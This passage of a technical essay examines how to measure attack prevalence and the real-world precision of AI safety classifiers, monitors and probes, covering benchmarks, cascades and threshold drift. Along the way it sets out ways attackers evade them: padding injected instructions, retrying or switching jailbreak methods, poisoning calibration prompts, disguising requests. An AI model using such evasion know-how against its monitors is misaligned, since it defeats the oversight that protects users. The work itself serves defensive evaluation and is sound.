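If the prevalence is 0.01%, estimating it to within a quarter of its value takes about 615,000 labeled samples, of which about 61 would be attacks. At 0.001%, it takes ten times as many samples.

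Detecting a problem takes fewer labels than measuring how common it is. Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had developed any new kind of misbehaviour, and planned to count one as found if it appeared at least ten times. In a sample of about 700,000 items, any behaviour with a prevalence of at least 0.0029% would appear about 20 times or more on average, and would have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The plan assumes that the audit would recognise any behaviour that appeared ten times, and the only evidence for that was a single earlier case.

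Language models have made samples of this size affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that, at Pinterest, labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review. But the model also makes errors, and if its false-positive rate is as high as the prevalence, about half of the items it labels as violations are not violations.

A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by concentrating them where attacks are most likely. Wei and colleagues recommend this for platforms that must report the accuracy of their moderation under the European Union's Digital Services Act. They interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall, and point out that estimating recall from a random sample takes an extremely large number of labels. They propose stratified sampling, in which a trained classifier sorts the content into bands and reviewers label a different share of each band.

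In the example with 50 missed attacks, suppose 40 are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. Reviewers could read all 10,000 and a random 21,500 of the other 989,450. They would then scale up the number of attacks found in the random sample and add the number found in the top 10,000. This estimate has a standard error of about 21 missed attacks, the same as the estimate from a random tenth, but needs less than a third as many labels.

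The estimate is right on average, but a single survey could be far off. In about four surveys out of five, the low-scoring sample would contain none of its band's ten attacks, and the developer would estimate 40 misses. In most of the others, it would contain one, which counts as 46, and the estimate would be 86. A new kind of jailbreak that the classifier doesn't recognise would also get a low score, and so fall in the part of the traffic that reviewers sample least.

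Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method. It draws items with probability proportional to a weight, which is the item's number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. When calculating prevalence, Pinterest divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so a violation that was unlikely to be selected counts for more. The risk score affects only which items the labeller sees, never the label. If the model that produces the scores gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. However, if sampling relies too heavily on the scores, a few items with very large weights in the estimate can dominate the result.

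### Why prevalence is not a constant

A careful measurement can go out of date quickly. Williams and colleagues graded replies from four successive models, and found these numbers of rule-breaking replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
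| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Some of this variation comes from differences in what the models refuse. But rates also changed while a single model was in use, and for the typical category they changed more than they did between models. Changes in what users asked for or OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions could explain that.

Detection rates also drift, partly because attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A developer who kept using the original detection rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula would underestimate the number of attacks by about 5%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. The error would be far larger if a new jailbreak defeated the detector completely.

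Prevalence presumably also differs between products and groups of users, because a coding agent, a public chatbot and a service for virologists receive different requests. No developer appears to have published attack rates for each of these. The ChatGPT figures exclude OpenAI's coding agent and its API, so they are weak evidence of prevalence in either.

A few accounts may also send most of the attacks. Suppose 20,000 accounts send 50 exchanges each, and 100 of the million exchanges are attacks. If 100 accounts send one attack each, 0.5% of accounts are attackers. If two accounts send nothing but attacks, only 0.01% of accounts are attackers. The prevalence per exchange is 0.01% in both cases, but in the second the developer could bring it to zero by banning two accounts. A survey taken on a day when those two accounts were inactive would find no attacks.

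Prompt injections on the web are concentrated in this way, though no comparable data on chatbot accounts seem to be public. The 12,075 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main search came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. When attacks cluster like this, the usual formulas make an estimate look more certain than it is, because 50 attacks from one account are not 50 independent observations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* deals with a similar problem, since many of the comments it analyzes come from the same scientific papers. It calculates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single comparisons, and a developer could resample whole accounts.

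Finally, measured prevalence depends on what reviewers agree to call harmful. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies rather than whether users were in distress, so this is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's prevalence estimates. Still, if experts disagree on about a quarter of difficult cases, the measured rate of a rare problem could depend a lot on who labels them.

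The definition of an attack matters at least as much. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly 15,400 injections across all their sources. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. Someone who regards the first two groups as legitimate self-defence would find a much lower prevalence of attacks in the same pages.

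When reviewers label traffic, false alarms are easier to correct than missed attacks. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless exchange in 10,000 as an attack, a million exchanges with 100 real attacks will appear to contain about 200. A panel of experts can reread those 200 and remove most of the mistakes, but it can't reread the other 999,800 to find attacks the first reviewers missed.

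## What do published detection and false-positive rates say about deployment?

Published detection and false-positive rates come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labeled items. Benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does, and their attacks and harmless items may not resemble those in deployment.

### Test sets full of attacks

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents hijacked by prompt injections or other attacks. In the test sets with both normal and anomalous items, attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC.

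They ran several detectors on two benchmarks to find out what such tests don't show. AgentDrift contains synthetic sessions written by a language model, and AgentDojo contains recorded runs in which real models encountered planted instructions. One detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, based on which tools the agent called and on features such as session length. Its AUROC on AgentDrift is 0.879. About 80% of its alarms are correct on the test set, where roughly half the sessions are attacks (831 attacks and 825 harmless sessions). If only 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of alarms would be correct. At that rate, a team auditing 1,000 sessions would get 203 alarms, about 15 of them real. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, 0.4% of alarms would be correct.

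| Detector | Benchmark | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tool calls | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
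| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Meta released AlignmentCheck, a monitor that gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions to check at each step whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. A single flagged step flags the whole session. On AgentDojo, the version with Llama, an open model, and the version with Claude have almost the same AUROC, but the Claude version has more than three times the precision because its operating point produces far fewer false alarms. On AgentDrift, the Claude version does slightly worse. Even the 32% precision is uncertain, because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless sessions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 59%.

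A useless classifier can also get a respectable score on a balanced test set. Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. If half the items are harmful, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 score of 0.667. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from the innocent-looking early steps of a plan that it will end in an unethical act. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, higher than GPT-4o's average of 0.613.

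Unlike most benchmarks, *PreAct-Bench* also reports precision at a stated prevalence, 8%. Excluding the model used to help write the test, Gemma 3 27B had the best F1 score in the main comparison, but its precision at 8% prevalence was only 34.9%, and it missed 13.9% of unethical plans. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 30.8%. The paper's targets were a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%, and no model in the comparison met both. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest, with 89% precision and a 27% miss rate.

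The 8% is a guess based on studies of malicious questions to chatbots, and the paper acknowledges that this isn't the rate at which agents misbehave. If 1% of plans were unethical, Gemma's precision would be about 6%.

Huang and colleagues' detector of economic announcements had a precision of 18.3%, although its earlier results suggested 95.5%. They also simulated two detectors with rules that sound similarly strict. The first accepts a two-minute price move larger than ten standard deviations of one-second moves, and the second accepts one larger than three standard deviations of two-minute moves. Random prices wander about 11 times as far in two minutes as in one second, so the first rule requires only 0.9 standard deviations of two-minute moves. It accepts 36% of periods with no event, compared with 0.27% for the second. With events in 2% of periods, their precisions were 5.3% and 88.2%.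 This difference would not show up in a test made up only of real events.

### Easy cases and hard cases

Bayes' rule can correct a benchmark's precision for prevalence, but only if the detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same in deployment. They often don't, because both depend on which harmful and harmless cases the researchers tested. In medicine this is called the spectrum effect, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. A blood test for cancer looks most accurate when researchers compare patients with advanced disease to healthy volunteers. It will probably do worse on patients whose diagnosis is in doubt, missing more early cancers and raising more false alarms among people with other illnesses.

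Abbasi and colleagues found that, at the same threshold, their logistic regression flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. With attacks at 2%, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table is based on the benchmark's mix, in which 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives. Replacing ordinary sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as making attacks about three times rarer.

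The detector also flags 21.8% of sessions in which an attack was attempted but failed. Whether those are false alarms depends on what the detector is used for. A security team may well want to know about failed attacks, but a filter that halts the agent would interrupt work that was going fine.

The same thing happens with classifiers that read prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and GradSafe, which checks how a model's gradients respond to a prompt. The tests used ordinary requests and an over-refusal benchmark of harmless prompts that classifiers tend to block. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers of the same names on 417 harmless prompts, each matched in topic to a harmful one.

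| Classifier | False-positive rate on ordinary prompts | On an over-refusal benchmark | On harmless prompts matched to harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1.37% | 2.20% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 0.12% | 0.20% | 12% |

The last column is only loosely comparable with the others, because the two papers set the classifiers up differently and may have used different versions. Still, those differences alone are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap for GradSafe. The matched prompts are difficult to classify. For example, one asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades, and its harmful counterpart asks how to make a bomb. OpenAI's o3, used as a filter, wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, and a classifier called PromptGuard flagged all of them.

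A small number of hard negatives can therefore cause a large share of false alarms. Suppose they make up 1% of harmless traffic, and a classifier flags 12% of them and 0.12% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 0.24%, and about half of its false alarms come from hard negatives. Testing it only on ordinary prompts would give a rate of 0.12%, about half the true rate.

No one appears to have published false-positive rates for Llama Guard or GradSafe on real traffic. The nearest figure is from Anthropic's newer system, which refuses 0.05% of queries, so its false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. This is much lower than Llama Guard's 1.37% on ordinary prompts, but the gap doesn't show that real traffic is easier than a benchmark, because Anthropic uses different classifiers that cover a narrower range of dangers and have a threshold chosen to refuse very little.

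Detection rates vary even more. In tests by Min and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 detected 97% of prompts from GCG, an attack that appends computer-optimized strings to a request, but only 1.5% of sessions from ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Its average detection rate over six types of attack was 61%, but a different selection of attacks could have produced almost any average between those two rates.

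A classifier can also catch attacks that would have failed anyway. In a test by Min and colleagues, JBShield, which reads the main model's internal representations, flagged 23% of attacks on average but prevented no harmful replies. The model gave harmful replies to 11.0% of attacks both with and without JBShield, because JBShield caught only attacks that would have failed without it.

### Detectors that learned the benchmark

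Abbasi and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs fell between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The logistic regression detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the Dojo sessions were not too hard to classify.

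The most extreme case was a word-frequency detector that had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, with no false alarms at its threshold, but 0.520 on AgentDojo. It had apparently learned how the synthetic data were written. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary sessions but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the score, because many other words also distinguish the two classes. AgentDojo's classes can also be distinguished by wording, since at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the ordinary sessions.

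AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did transfer, with an AUROC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo. This fits the idea that judging whether an action serves the user is closer to the real task than recognizing phrases. But Meta had evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo before releasing it, so the result may overstate how well it transfers. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

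It shows why testing on a second source of data matters. Of the eleven evaluations in the audit, six had neither such a test nor a check that the detector could learn the new data at all, and the other five had only partial versions of these.

### Thresholds that stop working

A classifier's error rates can also change after deployment, even if nobody modifies it. This can happen to probes, which are small classifiers that take the main model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Probes need little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. But when the developer updates the model, the activations change, and so do the probe's scores.

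Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect a probe's false-positive rate. They built probes for openly available models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with a later version and kept the same probe and threshold. Across 18 tests covering 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven.

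In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update, or from about 10,000 to about 151,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase in false alarms.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it measures only ranking. Suppose harmless items' scores follow a normal distribution. A threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold is then 1.33 standard deviations above the mean and 9% of harmless items exceed it. The proportional increase is larger for stricter thresholds. The same shift would raise a false-positive rate of 0.05% to 1.1%, which is 22 times higher.

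Scores can also move down. When Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2, false alarms fell by about 95% and the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. This might look like an improvement, since users would complain less and reviewers would have fewer flags to read.

It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Eight of the ten large increases were in a first group of nine tests, most of which replaced a raw base model with a version trained to follow instructions. Few developers would make that change to a model that a working filter depends on. The second group mostly tested updates between models that already followed instructions, and three of its nine tests moved past the limits. The groups also differed in their data and prompt formats, and none of the probes came from a deployed system.

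To correct the threshold, the developer can run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. This needs no new labels, and in the first group it brought the average false-positive rate back to within 4% of its target. But with 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who could replace ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts could raise it substantially. When Shire and Kim tried this, the probe flagged fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

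A change in what users do can have a similar effect. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their detectors had seen in training, to imitate agents with unfamiliar tools. With unchanged thresholds, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the neural network's from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training largely solved this for the neural network, whose false-positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

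### How little a small test proves

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on n harmless items and sees no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is F and the items are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − F)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for F gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher rate would produce at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the upper limit on F with 95% confidence.

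The developer therefore needs to test about 6,000 harmless items and get no false alarms to show that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%. The next table applies the limit to the earlier example, in which the classifier catches 95% of attacks and 0.01% of exchanges are attacks.

| Harmless items tested with no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Precision at that limit |
|---|---|---|
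| 805 | 0.37% | 2.5% |
| 1,805 | 0.17% | 5.4% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 49% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 90% |

The first two rows are realistic. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, uses 805 ordinary prompts and 1,000 from an over-refusal benchmark, and Min and colleagues used the same two sources. Even if a classifier made no errors on all 1,805 prompts, about 19 in 20 of its alarms in deployment could still be false.

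JBShield raised one false alarm in 1,805 harmless inputs, a rate of 0.06%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0014% to 0.31%. If JBShield catches 23% of attacks and attacks are 0.01% of traffic, its precision could be anywhere from 0.7% to 62%. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision on *PreAct-Bench*, but this result comes from at most about 1,000 harmless plans, so a false-positive rate of 0.3% is still possible. At that rate, its precision would be about 95% at the benchmark's prevalence of 8%, but only about 2% at a prevalence of 0.01%.

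Six thousand items is also the minimum, and a test that size allows no false alarms. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.04% meets the 0.05% target but would pass only about 9% of the time. A developer who wants to allow one false alarm needs about 9,500 items, and more if many of them come from the same template or user.

Small samples also make detection rates uncertain, though this matters less for precision. Llama Guard missed three of 100 GCG attacks, so its true miss rate for such prompts could plausibly be as low as 0.6% or as high as 8.5%.

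These intervals account only for sampling error, and they assume that the test items come from the same source as the traffic. A test on a million cooking questions could establish a tiny false-positive rate for cooking questions but leave the rate for virologists' questions unknown.

### Attackers who keep trying

A benchmark runs each attack once or a set number of times, but a real attacker whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^k. This chance passes 50% at the 14th attempt and 95% at the 59th.

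Attempts aren't independent. A classifier that recognizes a particular trick may catch it every time, so repeating it would be useless. But attackers can also learn from their failures and switch tricks. The average detection rate for Llama Guard gives the six types of attack equal weight, though an attacker would not use them equally. They could settle on ActorAttack, which nearly always got past the classifier, although the main model still gave a harmful reply in only 16% of those sessions.

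Attackers can also study the classifier and exploit its weaknesses. Abbasi and colleagues noticed that some of their detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, part of which the attacker writes. When they added 1,200 characters of padding to each planted instruction, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, and the neural network's from 68% to zero. They didn't check whether agents would still obey the padded instructions. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited included attackers who adapt to the detector.

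Xin and colleagues are more optimistic about filters. They ran ten known jailbreak methods against six filters and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of them. They concluded that earlier work, which tested models without filters, had exaggerated the threat. That criticism is fair, but most of these attacks were designed to fool the main model, not a filter. PromptGuard, one of the filters that caught the most attacks, also flagged every harmless prompt in their matched set.

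The individual filters had large gaps. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 100% of the prompts that one attack method aimed at the model Qwen2.5-7B. It flagged only 4% of those from another method, which hides the request inside a coding task, so an attacker who tried both would soon find that the second usually evades the filter.

Repeated attempts make an attacker easier to catch. If a classifier detects 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker would trigger 19 flags on average before the first success. A developer that tracks flags by account might notice this and step in. That is less likely if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, or practises on a private copy of the classifier, which is possible if the developer has released it openly.

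## How do deployed systems cut false alarms without missing more attacks?

Raising a classifier's threshold cuts false alarms but lets more attacks through. A developer who wants fewer false alarms at the same detection rate needs more information about each exchange. That information can come from a second classifier that rechecks what the first one flagged, or from other exchanges on the same account.

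### Testing suspicious exchanges twice

A cascade is a form of repeated testing. If a million exchanges include 100 attacks, prevalence is 0.01%. If the first stage catches 99% of the attacks and flags 5.5% of all traffic, the second stage receives 55,000 exchanges, including 99 attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report the 5.5% flag rate for Anthropic's newer system, while the 99% catch rate is an assumption.

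Only 0.18% of the first stage's flags are correct, so it would be a very poor filter on its own. But this means attacks make up 0.18% of the exchanges the second stage receives, about 18 times their prevalence in all traffic. Suppose the second stage catches 96% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 0.74% of the harmless exchanges.

| | Exchanges | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
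| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 55,000 | 99 | 0.18% |
| Flagged by both stages | about 500 | 95 | 19% |

If the second stage screened all traffic alone with the same error rates, it would raise about 7,400 false alarms and have a precision of 1.3%. This comparison slightly overstates the cascade's advantage. The harmless exchanges that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the first, so the second stage's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower than 0.74%.

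An attack has to trigger both stages, so the detection rates multiply: 99% × 96% ≈ 95%. Two stages that each catch 90% of the attacks they receive would catch 81% together, and a third such stage would reduce that to 73%. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low. A false alarm there only uses some extra computing, but an attack missed there never reaches the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that this could help attackers, who may need to evade only the weaker model.

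### When both stages make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes make a second classifier less useful. Let F₁ and F₂ be the two classifiers' false-positive rates on all harmless traffic. The share of harmless exchanges that both flag is

F₁F₂ + c,

where c is the covariance, which is positive if the classifiers flag the same harmless exchanges more often than chance would predict. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* uses this formula for combining tests for a disease of sheep.

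Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless traffic and the second would wrongly flag 1%. If their errors are independent, both wrongly flag 0.055% of it. A correlation of just 0.1 between their errors raises that to about 0.28%, five times as many false alarms. If the first stage flags everything that the second would wrongly flag, the combined rate is 1%, so the first stage saves computation but removes no false alarms.

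It helps if both stages catch the same attacks. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among the cases the first has flagged. If two stages each catch 90% of attacks and miss the same ones, they catch 90% together, rather than the 81% they would catch if their misses were independent. Ideally, the stages would agree about attacks but make different mistakes about harmless exchanges.

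HIV programmes apply the same reasoning. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) recommends diagnosing HIV only after three positive tests in a row, and choosing tests that share as few false reactions as possible. It cites a model of 100,000 people, 0.5% of whom have HIV. Requiring three positive tests instead of two cuts false positive diagnoses from about 48 to one and raises precision from 91.2% to 99.8%, while missed infections rise from five to six. The total cost rises by only 0.1%, because everyone takes the first test but only about 500 people need the third.

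*A Human Immunodeficiency Virus Screening Algorithm* (Shima-Sano, Yamada and colleagues, 2010), a study of 6,461 pregnant women in Japan, had a prevalence closer to that of the million exchanges. The first test was positive for 27 women, only one of whom had HIV, a precision of 3.7%. A second test, from another manufacturer, cleared the other 26. The study can't show how many infections the pair of tests would miss, because it found only one and didn't give a confirmatory test to the women who were negative on the first. The comparison with safety classifiers is also limited because attackers can experiment until they find something that the first stage lets through.

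### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The first prototype was robust but unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*.

An improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement. This version covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic extended the method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. In a week-long public challenge against the chemical-weapons version, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy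 that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, is a cascade in which a probe reads the main model's activations and escalates some exchanges to a separate language model. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the language model, so a strong score from the probe can outweigh an uncertain one from the language model. Anthropic ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

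The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The first figure is an increase over the main model's own refusals, counted per conversation, for chemical weapons only. The second is a total, counted per query, for a different model and period. Cunningham and colleagues also compare four systems that they built and ran themselves:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by red-teamers | Production traffic refused |
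|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the first system and the last. The largest drop came from reading prompts and replies together. Adding a cascade barely changed the refusal rate, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it, although the systems guarded different models at different times. The cascade's main benefit was making an accurate classifier practical for Anthropic to run.

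The final system costs about 40 times less than the single exchange classifier, and simple arithmetic explains much of the saving. If the first stage costs C₁ per exchange, the second costs C₂, and a share f of traffic reaches the second stage, then the average cost is

C₁ + f × C₂.

In the cascade of two language models, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second stage on everything. Using a probe as the first stage costs almost nothing, so with 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Much of the remaining saving came from a newer, cheaper second-stage model.

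Red-teamers, whom Anthropic paid to look for weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is encouraging, but the counts are small. If vulnerabilities were as easy to find as in the first system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between campaigns, which makes the results harder to compare. A universal jailbreak could still exist even though the paid volunteers found none. They also found none in the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

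### What a flag rate of 0.05% implies

The precision of 19% in the worked example doesn't depend on how the two stages divide the work. Bayes' rule needs only the prevalence, the detection rate and the flag rate:

0.01% × 95% / 0.05% = 19%.

Only the 0.05% is a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues give no precision for production traffic, and the answer changes a great deal with the other two numbers:

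| Prevalence | Precision if the system detects 95% of attacks | Precision if it detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.03% | 57% | 30% |

A lower flag rate doesn't show whether a system still catches as many attacks. By the same formula, a developer who cuts flags from 0.38% to 0.05% while catching the same attacks raises precision from 2.5% to 19%. If the new system catches only half as many attacks, precision still rises to 9.5%, and users would welcome the lower refusal rate just as much. A flag rate also applies only to the set of rules it was measured under, so the 0.05% does not apply to the much broader filters Anthropic later gave Fable 5.

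### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced the same trade-off with cyberattacks, where harmful requests look much like ordinary programming or security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) scored their classifiers with a weighted average of error rates, giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. They reasoned that attacks are rare and that blocking an occasional hard negative is acceptable.

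The score gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, but its weights apply to error rates rather than individual errors. If 0.01% of traffic is attacks, a one-percentage-point rise in the false-positive rate adds about 10,000 false alarms per million exchanges, while a ten-point rise in the miss rate adds ten missed attacks. These two changes count equally in the score, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

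Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 because the classifiers were missing too many attacks. For the probe they eventually selected, this reduced misses on short attacks from 17% to 9% but raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. At that higher false-alarm rate, if 0.01% of prompts were attacks, about 1.3% of flagged prompts would be attacks. The ordinary short prompts in the test were all about coding, so the false-alarm rate on general traffic may be lower.

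Long inputs caused the most trouble. The test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the error rates depended on how a probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.5% | 99% |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 0% | 88% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (one version) | 82% | 0% |
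| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens (selected probe) | 1.2% | 3% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The selected probe averages scores over short windows and then takes the highest average, so one stray token is less likely to trigger it. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much to train.

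In the Gemini cascade, the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best version called Flash for less than 10% of prompts and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. If the probe gives a harmless prompt a very high score, no second stage corrects the mistake, unlike in Anthropic's design.

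Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the probes now running in Gemini. They don't claim to have solved deliberate evasion. In one test, a language model disguised attack requests to get them past a filter. The selected probe missed 42% of them, while Flash alone missed 21%.

### Adding classifiers to catch more attacks

A cascade flags an exchange only if it crosses the first stage's threshold. A developer worried about misses could instead flag any exchange that either of two classifiers flags. This catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the total number of false alarms fixed.

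Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, made that comparison for seven classifiers, four that read text and three that read activations. The test used 344 harmful requests that the main model refused in one wording and answered in another. When set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the best single classifier missed 153 of these requests. Flagging a prompt when either of two classifiers flagged it cut the misses to 108 for the best pair, but raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. At that rate, the best single classifier missed 116. When Karne held each pair's total false-positive rate to 1%, no pair using this rule beat the best single classifier. Averaging the two classifiers' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs.

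Much of this is because the classifiers tend to miss the same requests. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The main model also tended to miss the requests that the classifiers missed. When the requests were worded least explicitly, every classifier caught a larger share of those the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Multiplying the model's miss rate by the classifier's would therefore underestimate the miss rate of the whole system.

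At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging a probe with a language model made attacks much less likely to succeed, which seems to conflict with this result. But they showed only that the probe's scores were less correlated with the language model's than two language models' scores were with each other, not that the errors were independent. Their classifiers read replies as well as prompts and covered a narrower set of dangers. Both results suggest measuring how much the classifiers' errors overlap before adding another classifier.

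Better training may help more. Karne retrained one of the classifiers on several wordings of each harmful and harmless request. The retrained classifier detected 89% of the harmful requests that the model answers, up from 24%.

### Judging accounts over time

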